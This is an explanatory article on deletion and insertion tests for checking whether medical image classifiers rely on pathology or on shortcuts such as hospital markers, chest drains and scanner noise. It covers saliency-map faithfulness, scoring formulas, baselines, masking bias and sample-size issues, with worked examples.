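# Deletion tests for whether medical image classifiers rely on pathology or scanner artefacts

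## What a deletion test asks of a medical image classifier

In a deletion test, an experimenter removes part of an image, fills the gap with something neutral and records how the classifier's output changes. In medical imaging, auditors use these tests to find out whether a classifier that scores well relies on signs of disease or on other content that is correlated with the diagnosis, such as the marks of a hospital, a scanner or a treatment.

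Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana hospital network. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a neural network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

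The same researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens differ between hospitals. A pneumonia classifier could therefore do well by using the token to recognise the hospital where a third of the X-rays are positive.

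The heatmaps can't show whether the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity, because they come from the network that identified hospitals. Zech and colleagues came closer to an answer by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. With 5% pneumonia at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. So the networks did exploit the hospital's identity when it was informative. It is still unknown which pixels they used to identify the hospital. The obvious next step is to cover the token, then the lungs, and see which change affects the pneumonia output.

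### What the classifier outputs, and how AUROC grades it

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for each diagnosis it covers. Users treat the number as a probability and choose a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The number does not show which part of the image produced it.

The scores above are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the outputs rank the cases, so it doesn't require a threshold.

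A rule can get a good AUROC for pneumonia just by knowing which hospital an X-ray came from. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH collection, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, using only the hospital and none of the pixels. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it puts them in the right order 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80), in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and ties them in the remaining 25%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

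### Saliency maps, faithfulness and plausibility

The usual way to inspect a classifier is with a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel or patch by its supposed importance to one prediction. Grad-CAM, among the most common methods, works backwards from the output to estimate how strongly each location in the network's last convolutional layer raised it, then overlays the result on the image as a coarse heatmap. Other methods use a transformer's attention weights, or hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

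A map is plausible if it marks what a clinician would look at, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) point out that a map can have either quality without the other. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token. A map that highlights the token is faithful but implausible, and it correctly reveals a fault in the classifier. A map that highlights a cloudy patch of lung instead is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this second case more worrying because nobody can distinguish such a map by eye from a faithful map of a sound classifier.

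Unfaithful maps are easy to produce. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares maps from a working network with maps from the same network after it had lost all ability to classify. The two sets correlated perfectly for Eigen-CAM and at 0.92 for LayerCAM. Such maps mostly trace the structure of the image. On a chest X-ray, that structure is largely lungs, ribs and heart, which are the areas a radiologist hopes to see highlighted.

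### Three kinds of acquisition artefact

An acquisition artefact is any image content that comes from the equipment, its settings, the site or the handling of the image rather than from the patient's disease. It becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in a dataset. For example, a marker that looks the same at every hospital is an artefact but not a shortcut.

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) divide such confounders into external ones, meaning tags and hospital devices visible in the image, and imaging ones, such as noise, blur or differences in intensity. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) similarly distinguish localised shortcuts, which they imitate with small squares pasted into the image, from diffuse ones, which they imitate with faint noise all over it. It helps an auditor to separate treatment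 devices from tags within the external group.

Localised marks include text, rulers, side markers and colour charts. In the public skin-lesion images collected for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), coloured calibration patches appear in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A classifier that learns "patch means benign" can therefore get nearly half the benign cases right without examining the lesion. Marks like these are the easiest artefacts to delete cleanly because they have a clear outline and usually sit away from the lesion or organ. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped side markers between X-rays. This shifted their COVID-19 classifiers' output more than swapping random patches of the same size did,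 which is direct evidence from a disease model that the pneumonia heatmaps don't provide.

Treatment traces include chest drains and pacemakers. A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and many X-rays labelled with pneumothorax show a patient who already has a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found drains in 80% of the positive test cases in a widely used dataset. A standard classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 on the cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without, although the untreated patients are the ones in danger. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, give the pacemaker as the equivalent for heart disease.

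A drain comes from treatment rather than the scanner, so it stretches the word "acquisition". It still acts as a shortcut in the same way, and it causes two problems that a text marker does not. A drain often lies across the lung where the disease would be visible, so deleting either the drain or the signs of disease tends to damage the other. Hospitals everywhere also treat pneumothorax with drains, so a classifier that depends on them may still perform well at a new hospital, and external testing would not reveal the problem.

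The remaining artefacts come from sensor noise, denoising filters and contrast processing, which leave a signal across the whole image, often one that no human can see. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied a technique that images tissue with laser light and ultrasound. Their networks could distinguish two machines of the same make and model, even after the researchers had corrected the images for known faults. Given only a patch covering about 1% of the image, the networks still reached an AUROC of 0.98, or 0.74 when the patch held only one wavelength of light. When machine and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, the disease classifiers used the machine's signature. An auditor who blacks out 99% of such an image may therefore leave the shortcut usable. Heatmaps also help less here, because most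 ways of reading them assume that a person can see the cue, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*.

Real scanners often leave more than one kind of trace. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, saw signs of a scanner shortcut in a chest X-ray model but could not tell whether it was localised or diffuse. One manufacturer's images had both distinctive noise and an "R" in the corner.

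### The heatmap, the model or the dataset

Deletion tests come in several forms, and much confusion in the literature comes from running one form and drawing a conclusion that only another form can support. It helps to decide beforehand what the test is meant to establish.

| On trial | What the auditor deletes | Which model makes the predictions | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heatmap | Pixels in order of their saliency | The existing model | Whether the map ranks highly the pixels this model uses |
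| The trained model | A chosen area, such as the lungs or everything except the lungs | The existing model | Whether this model's output depends on that area |
| The dataset | Pixels in both the training and the test images | A new model trained on the altered images | Whether what remains still predicts the label |

To grade a heatmap, the auditor removes the most salient pixels first and plots the model's output against the share removed, which gives the deletion curve. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early, so the area under the curve, called the deletion score, should be low. For an insertion curve, the auditor instead restores pixels to an empty or blurred image, and a high area is good. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for a breast MRI classifier. In one malignant case, all the class-specific heatmap methods marked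 the lesion, and their maps would have looked about equally good to a clinician. Over the test set, however, the methods' deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for removing patches in random order.

Papers use "AUC" for both deletion scores and AUROC, which are areas under a curve and usually lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses the label for deletion and insertion curves, while Juodelyte and colleagues use it for AUROC. AUROC compares a classifier's outputs with the true diagnoses over many patients. A deletion score describes a heatmap and a model together, and can come from a single image with no known diagnosis. The breast MRI classifier had an AUROC of 0.73. A deletion score of 0.336 was the joint best result in the comparison, but an AUROC that low would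 have made the classifier worse than chance.

A good deletion score supports the heatmap but doesn't show that the classifier relies on pathology. A heatmap that correctly exposes reliance on a hospital token also gets an excellent score. To test the classifier itself, the auditor has to choose the area to delete on medical grounds, starting from the region of interest, the anatomy where the disease should be visible. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested chest X-ray classifiers this way and found that they did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left, for all five diagnoses. The test doesn't use a heatmap, so a faulty heatmap can't explain the result.

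Retraining on edited images produces a new model, whose performance doesn't show what the original classifier relies on. If a model trained on X-rays with the lungs blanked out still predicts pneumonia, the dataset holds information about the label outside the lungs, but the classifier already running in a hospital may or may not use it. Similarly, if an auditor covers every metal token, retrains, and finds the AUROC unchanged, the old model may still have depended on the token. The new model may have learned to identify the hospital from other parts of the image. In the NIH images Zech and colleagues examined, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

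Masking can itself spoil any of these tests. A masked X-ray is unlike anything in the training data (a distribution shift), so the classifier's output may change because of the mask rather than the content it removed. The mask's outline can also reveal the diagnosis. For example, a mask cut to fit an enlarged heart still shows that the heart is enlarged.

### Origins

Deletion tests predate their use in medicine. Nauta and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus covered one section of a photograph after another with a grey box and noted how the predicted probabilities changed. Other researchers in the 2010s used a heatmap to rank pixels, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a supposedly meaningless value and measured the drop in the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised deletion and insertion curves.

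In 2018 Hooker, Erhan and colleagues questioned what the decline meant in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the accuracy of an existing network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them had survived. The original network had failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining after every removal, a method they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

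## Running a deletion curve on a trained classifier

Retraining, as Hooker and colleagues proposed, produces a new model, while the heatmap an auditor wants to grade belongs to the old one. To grade it, the auditor has to run the deletion curve on the existing classifier and compare the result with suitable baselines. The steps are:

1. Pick an image and a diagnosis, and compute the saliency map for that diagnosis.
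2. Divide the image into pixels or square patches and rank them from most to least salient. The ranking stays fixed from here on.
3. Remove the pixels or patches in that order, in K equal steps, until none of the original image remains. Every gap gets the same kind of replacement, such as the image's average colour or, in a method called ROAD, a noisy interpolation from the surrounding pixels.
4. After each step, run the classifier and record its output for the diagnosis chosen at the start, even if another diagnosis has overtaken it.
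5. Plot the output against the share removed and compute the area under the curve.

Write p(k) for the output after k steps, so that p(0) belongs to the intact image and p(K) to the fully replaced one. Joining the points with straight lines gives the deletion score:

D = [½p(0) + p(1) + … + p(K−1) + ½p(K)] / K

D is the average height of the curve. If the outputs are probabilities, it lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, use a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to the number of features. This gives much larger values but doesn't change the ranking of the maps for any one image.

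For the insertion score, write q(0) to q(K) for the outputs as the auditor restores patches to a blank or blurred image in the same order:

I = [½q(0) + q(1) + … + q(K−1) + ½q(K)] / K

For insertion, higher is better. Some papers instead describe two orders of deletion. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early when the most relevant patches are removed first, and stay high until late when the least relevant are removed first. If both tests use the same replacement, insertion is least-relevant-first deletion run backwards, because restoring the top 10% of patches to a blank image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 90% from the original.

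Deletion and insertion scores can still disagree badly. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 saliency methods on three networks and ten medical image datasets from the public MedMNIST collection. In its supplementary results for breast ultrasound with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of the 11 methods (0.411) and the worst insertion score (0.474), so a paper that reported only one score could have ranked it first or last.

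### A worked curve

Suppose a pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.92. An auditor removes the image in four steps, once in the order of a saliency map and once in a random order, with these invented results:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency order | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random order | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

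In saliency order the score is (0.46 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.30. In random order it is (0.46 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.55. Both curves have the same endpoints because the order doesn't affect the intact image or the fully replaced one, so the whole difference of 0.25 comes from the ranking. The auditor can conclude that the saliency map gives high ranks to the pixels this classifier relies on.

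Now suppose the first quarter removed was the corner of the film that holds the hospital's side marker, and the outputs were the same as before. The score would still be 0.30 and the map would be just as faithful, but the classifier would be relying on a shortcut. D doesn't take anatomy into account, so the auditor also has to check where the deleted pixels lie.

### Adding the location of the deleted pixels

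The simplest check is how many of the early deletions fall inside the region of interest. The auditor outlines the lungs, by hand or with a segmentation model, and calculates what percentage of the first 10% or 25% of removed pixels are inside the outline. If the lungs fill 40% of the X-ray, a random order would score about 40%, while the map in the example scores 0%.

It also helps to note how much of the drop came from deleting those pixels. In the example, the output fell by 0.84 in total, and deleting the corner accounted for 0.52 of that, or 62%. The auditor shouldn't take the remaining 38% as the full contribution of the lungs, because the marker was already gone when the lungs were deleted and the output had little room left to fall.

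The share of early deletions that fall inside the lesion is not a useful measure when lesions are very small. In the retinal photographs used in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026), microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, covered a median of 0.027% of the image. Even with a perfect map, less than 0.3% of the first tenth of pixels deleted could fall on lesions that small. Coverage, the fraction of the lesion's area that is among the first pixels removed or restored, is a better measure for these lesions.

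Alghamdi and colleagues' results show why the location of the highlighted pixels should be reported with the score. They trained a network to detect four signs of diabetic eye disease, each with its own attention map, and trained it again without the term that pulls each map onto lesions outlined by experts. For haemorrhages in the DDR dataset, the network trained without that term had the higher insertion score, 0.908 against 0.890. But its first 10% of restored pixels covered only 59% of the haemorrhage area, compared with 82% for the other network, and 17% of those pixels lay outside the retina, compared with 1%. They conclude that the higher insertion score did not come from the lesion. The deletion scores, where lower is better, favoured the network trained with the term, at 0.540 against 0.707. Because the maps come from two separately trained networks, the figures reflect differences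 in what the networks learned as well as differences in the maps.

A heatmap can also fall on the right place when the prediction is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited three networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. They measured the overlap between heatmaps and boxes, not deletion scores. When a network named the wrong finding, its heatmap still overlapped the boxes more than expected by chance, often over a real abnormality with a different name. A reviewer who saw only the heatmap overlay could easily have taken it as support for the wrong diagnosis.

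### Pixels or patches, and how many steps

The unit of deletion should match the resolution of the map. The attention maps in the retinopathy study are 32 × 32 grids over images 1,024 pixels wide, so each cell assigns one value to 1,024 pixels. Ranking single pixels would mean ordering tied values or relying on differences that come only from interpolation. For a transformer, which cuts the image into fixed patches before processing it, those patches are the natural unit.

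Step size changes the score. If the auditor in the worked example had recorded the output only at 0, 50 and 100%, the saliency order would have scored 0.35 instead of 0.30, because a straight line from 0.92 to 0.20 misses the early drop. The random order would have stayed at 0.55. Scores are comparable only when the steps are the same, and it makes sense to take small steps at the start, where deletion guided by a faithful map lowers the output most. Alghamdi and colleagues used 20 steps of 5% each. If a map ranks every microaneurysm correctly, they are all deleted within the first step, and the curve can't show how early in that step the output fell.

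Some researchers stop the curve early. Samek and colleagues, whose method Hama and colleagues describe, replaced 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random noise and stopped after 100 blocks, about a sixth of the image. This keeps the test images more realistic, but the result isn't comparable with a full deletion score.

Compute is rarely a reason to use coarse steps. A test with 200 images, 20 steps, one saliency map and ten random orders takes 200 × 21 × 11 = 46,200 runs of the classifier and no training.

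### Which diagnosis, and which output

If the classifier covers several diagnoses, the auditor can follow its score for either the diagnosis it predicted or the one the patient has. The predicted diagnosis is the right choice for explaining a false alarm, and the true one is needed to explain a missed disease. Alghamdi and colleagues followed the true lesion on every test image that contained it, even when the network missed it. Kowsar and colleagues scored only images that the classifier got right, which they list as a limitation. This avoids grading explanations of near-random predictions, but it also removes the errors that an audit most needs to explain.

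Explaining only the top predicted finding for each X-ray can leave out whole diseases. Zain and colleagues did this, and their analysis lost pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). When images can show several diseases at once, it is safer to draw a separate curve for every diagnosis that matters.

A deletion curve can plot either the probability or the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Probabilities are easier to read but flatten out near 0 and 1. In a yes-or-no classifier, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 looks negligible on the curve, but the logit has dropped from 4.6 to 2.9. When a network divides probability among several diagnoses, the probability of one can also fall because the logit of another has risen. Hama and colleagues show that for logistic regression the best order of deletion is the same on both scales. This is not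 guaranteed for deep networks, so it is worth repeating the curve on logits when the starting probability is close to 1.

### Random orders, edge filters and what counts as a good score

A deletion score means little without the score of a random order on the same images. *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* (Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues, 2025) includes this baseline for a transformer that detects breast cancer in lymph-node slides cut into small square tiles. Random maps had a deletion score of 0.769, averaged first within each slide and then over slides. ViT-Shapley, which trains a second network to estimate how much each patch contributes on average when added to other patches, scored 0.187. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 0.646, much closer to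 the random maps.

That last score is surprising given the maps. A pathologist found that Integrated Gradients highlighted individual tumour cells, while Attention Rollout, a method that traces attention through the transformer's layers, tended to mark artefacts and background. Yet the two versions of Attention Rollout had better deletion scores, 0.530 and 0.441. One explanation is that the Integrated Gradients maps were less faithful to what the classifier used. Another is redundancy, which Rahnfeld and colleagues raise as a weakness of the test. If a map marks some of the tumour cells and the classifier can manage with the rest, deleting the marked ones changes little even though the classifier was using them. The deletion score alone can't separate the two explanations.

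Redundancy is also a reason to measure the random baseline rather than assume it. Hama and colleagues show that a straight line between the first and last outputs gives the correct random result on average only when each pixel adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of the others. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 as long as either of two tumour patches is visible and 0.1 once both are gone. If a share s of the image's many patches is removed at random, the chance that both tumour patches are gone is about s², so the average curve is 0.9 − 0.8s² and its area is about 0.63. The straight line gives 0.50. If the classifier instead needs both patches to return 0.9, the random score is about 0.37, and a worthless map would seem to beat the straight line.

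The gap between the insertion and deletion scores is a useful summary if both tests use the same replacement, such as a blur or a flat colour. A random ranking then gives the same score on both tests, on average, however the pixels interact, so the auditor knows in advance that its expected gap is zero. In the lymph-node study, the random maps came close to this, scoring 0.774 on insertion and 0.769 on deletion, while ViT-Shapley scored 0.974 and 0.187.

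A random deletion order should remove patches of the same size as the heatmap order does. Deleting by heatmap tends to remove connected blobs, while deleting single pixels at random leaves speckle all over the image, and a classifier may react to the speckle itself. Averaging over several random orders reduces the effect of chance.

Some methods fail to beat even a random order. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested several on brain scans and chest X-rays, using a relative of the insertion curve that plots the output against the amount of information restored. In some cases random masks did better than established methods. In the MedMNIST benchmark, the weakest baseline is a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions. On tissue images classified by ResNet-50, it had a deletion score of 0.355. The other ten methods ranged from 0.306 to 0.380,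 and four of them did worse than the baseline. This baseline still uses the network's gradients, so it isn't quite the same as a shuffled order.

An edge filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them and uses nothing from the classifier, is a harder baseline. Hama and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector. On an X-ray, deleting the edges first removes the outlines of the ribs, heart and lungs, which may well hurt the classifier more than deleting pixels in a random order. If a saliency map scores no better than the edge filter, the auditor has no evidence that the map contains anything specific to this model.

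Deletion scores also favour methods that work by deletion. ViT-Shapley and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, both estimate importance by blacking out patches. The lymph-node test also graded them by blacking out patches, which partly explains their lead over gradient methods.

Small differences in score between good maps deserve little weight, because a map can rank features correctly by the credit they deserve and still get a lower insertion score than one that doesn't. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three features that add 3, 2 and 1 to the output on their own, where the first two overlap by 1.5. Shapley values, which divide the credit fairly, are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring the features in that order produces outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Restoring the third feature before the second produces 3, 4 and 4.5, which gives a larger area under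 the insertion curve.

The best map also depends on the model. In tests by Kowsar and colleagues, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) came first on ResNet-50 but eleventh on a transformer when results were averaged over six measures, including deletion and insertion. An auditor therefore needs to run the curve on the classifier being audited before relying on a benchmark's recommendation.

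### Correcting for where the curve starts and ends

If a classifier's confidence is low before anything is deleted, its deletion score will be low even if deletion barely changes its output. Alghamdi and colleagues therefore also report the deletion drop, p(0) − D, and the insertion gain, I − q(0). For deletion, they filled the deleted areas with the mean colour of the retina. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

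The correction reverses one of their rankings. On the DDR images, soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches on the retina) had the lowest deletion score of the four lesions, 0.459, which taken alone would suggest the most faithful map. They also had the smallest drop, 0.233. Haemorrhages had a worse score, 0.540, but the largest drop, 0.370. The score and the drop add up to the average starting probability, which was 0.69 for soft exudates and 0.91 for haemorrhages. Soft exudates had the lower score because the network was less confident about them before deletion began.

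The drop corrects for the start of the curve but not the end. If a classifier still returns 0.5 for a blank image, no ranking can produce a large drop. Hama and colleagues correct for both endpoints by subtracting the area under the straight line between them. In the worked example that area is 0.50. The area under the saliency curve is 0.20 smaller, and the area under the random curve is 0.05 larger, so the line is not a substitute for a random order.

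Before running a deletion curve, the auditor should check that the classifier works, because the scores can still look respectable when it doesn't. ResNet-50 put nearly every image of one retinal collection in the MedMNIST benchmark into a single class, yet the saliency methods got deletion scores between 0.23 and 0.36 and insertion scores as high as 0.64.

### How many images, and what counts as one

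Deletion scores vary a lot between images. Kowsar and colleagues report a spread beside each score. With ResNet-50, the spread is about 0.06 for most methods on the tissue images mentioned above, and as high as 0.30 on one set of abdominal CT slices. If these spreads are standard deviations over images, an auditor would need about 35 images in the first case and about 865 in the second to estimate the mean score to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. Comparing two maps on the same images usually takes fewer, because much of the variation between images cancels out.

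Alghamdi and colleagues calculated bootstrap confidence intervals by resampling the test images with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the average each time. They also trained every network four times and counted a difference as significant only when it held in each matched pair of runs. By that standard, the extra training term improved the deletion score for five of the eight combinations of lesion and dataset. An auditor testing one finished classifier doesn't need repeated training runs but can still use the bootstrap.

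The unit to resample is the patient, not the image. The lymph-node study scored 17,343 tiles from only 38 slides. Tiles from one slide resemble each other, so they aren't independent, as Rahnfeld and colleagues warn. When they treated every tile as a separate observation, ViT-Shapley beat the better version of RISE on deletion with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁶, but the p-value was 1 when they compared slide averages. The slide-level result is the one to believe, and it gives no reason to prefer either method on deletion.

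In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) ran a deletion test on only 20 retinal photographs, five for each of four classes. Glaucoma had the lowest deletion score, 0.331 ± 0.176. They suggest that the classifier depends on a compact and correctly located region, but urge caution because the sample is small. If the ± is a standard deviation over the five images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.55. That range includes the scores for diabetic retinopathy (0.518) and healthy eyes (0.507), so the data don't establish that glaucoma differs from either.

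The cataract result is weaker still. The deletion score was 0.640, and the highest probability the network gave to any class on any test image was 0.716, so the average drop under deletion can't have been more than about 0.08. The insertion score was 0.618, lower than the deletion score. A random ranking could produce similar scores, and Abinash and Krishnamoorthy don't report a random baseline that would rule this out.

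## How masking can invalidate the curve

Every point on a deletion curve after the first comes from an image with pieces missing, and the classifier saw no such images in training. Training only determines what a network does with images like those in the training set, so it does not determine what score the classifier should give an X-ray with a grey square over one lung. If the score falls, the square may have covered evidence the classifier was using, or the square itself may have disrupted the calculation, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

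Masking can invalidate the curve even when the deleted region is filled with a "neutral" colour. Hooker and colleagues point out that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way, and training on whole images doesn't teach this.

In their ImageNet experiment, they filled the deleted pixels with the average colour, which is about as mild as a flat fill can be. With 90% of the pixels replaced, the existing network still scored only 0.5%, while the retrained networks scored 63.53%. Unfamiliarity with the altered images may not explain the whole gap, because the retrained networks may have learned cues that the old one never used, such as broad areas of colour instead of fine texture.

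### Errors in both directions

Errors caused by masking are easy to recognise in a classifier of everyday photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares covering half of each photograph. A ResNet-50's predictions were then concentrated in a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which fit a grid of black squares better than the original photographs. The same error is harder to recognise in a medical classifier because it appears as a diagnosis.

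*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain MRI classifier that correctly detected a tumour in the whole scan. When the researchers blacked out patches away from the tumour, the prediction changed to healthy, although the tumour was still visible. Predictions for masked scans generally shifted towards healthy, even when the researchers left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, unmasked.

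The drift could equally be towards disease, for example if the replacement looks like a lesion. The direction of the drift determines which mistake an auditor makes when deleting whole regions. The table shows this for an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and a classifier that might rely on the lungs or on a hospital's metal token.

| Deleted area | If masks push the output towards "healthy" | If masks push the output towards "pneumonia" |
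|---|---|---|
| The lungs | The output falls even if the classifier relied on the token, so the auditor misses a shortcut | The output stays high even if the classifier relied on the lungs, so the auditor reports a shortcut that isn't there |
| Everything except the lungs | The output falls even if the classifier relied on the lungs, so the auditor reports a shortcut that isn't there | The output stays high even if the classifier relied on the token, so the auditor misses a shortcut |

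Masking that pushes the classifier's output towards "healthy" also makes heatmaps harder to compare. The output for a diseased patient falls quickly whatever the order of deletion, so every heatmap gets a good score, and so does a random order.

Sridhar and colleagues judged the patches they covered to be medically irrelevant, but a classifier could still rely on a shortcut there and would fail in the same way once it was covered. Their remedy offers some evidence that the masks were at fault. Without changing the network, they fitted a linear correction to its outputs so that predictions on masked images matched those on whole images. The correction uses only the outputs, not the image, yet it reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. A consistent offset explains this better than lost evidence does. The drift also depended strongly on the share of the image masked, and a separate correction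 for each share worked better than a single one. An auditor therefore can't repair a deletion curve by subtracting the same amount from every point.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole image, including the masked area and its edges, so whatever fills that area enters the calculation. A vision transformer processes the image as a set of patches, and an experimenter can leave some of them out. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out squares 16 pixels wide for a ResNet-50 and dropping the matching patches for a transformer of similar size.

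The ResNet soon changed its predictions even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction did change, the new category tended to be related to the original.

A second experiment tested how this affects the grading of heatmaps. It used LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. For each network, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked squares according to four maps: the network's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other type of network, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from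 a random one. On the transformer, the network's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the copy's, and the other two had little effect.

After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on photographs with half the squares blacked out, its own map did best too. LIME builds its maps by masking, so the masks had probably spoiled both the maps and the test used to grade them. The masks also made the maps unstable. When the researchers made LIME maps for the original ResNet with eight fill colours, the top-ranked squares agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen squares would.

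A third experiment resembles deleting an artefact. The researchers blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models' predictions for other objects stayed the same, as they should have. The ResNet's predictions changed more often than the transformer's.

Using a transformer doesn't fully solve the masking problem if the auditor still blacks out parts of the image. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer with blacked-out squares did better than the ResNet but worse than a transformer with dropped patches. The brain MRI classifier whose predictions drifted towards "healthy" was also a transformer tested with black patches.

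For the ResNet, filling the squares with the average colour or with random colours gave much the same results as black. Blurring did less harm, but it left some of the evidence in place, since a person could still roughly identify a fully blurred photograph. Very large squares also did less harm than small ones, which is mildly encouraging for tests that remove a whole lung in one piece, though all these results come from everyday photographs.

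### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured how the replacement affected a medical classifier. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, each labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier was a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

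They compared seven saliency methods and ran the deletion test on the five that produce a separate map for each diagnosis. They deleted patches in four ways: painting them black, white, or the lowest intensity in the scan, or using attention masking, which removes them from the transformer's calculation. Each step deleted 5% of the scan. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order and for four of the methods, where lower is better.

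| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best map, HiResCAM, beat a random order by 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (0.340–0.353 and 0.348–0.363). With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. HiResCAM's score changed little, from 0.346 to 0.336. Almost all of the difference came from the random order, which lowered the output far more with black patches than with attention masking. An auditor who had used only black masking would have concluded that HiResCAM was no better than chance.

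The black-masking scores all lie just above one third. A network that returns the same three probabilities for every scan gives the correct diagnosis an average probability of exactly one third, if the three diagnoses are weighted equally, because the three probabilities add up to 1. So if the curves follow the correct diagnosis, these scores probably come from a network that stopped responding to the scan after the first few black patches.

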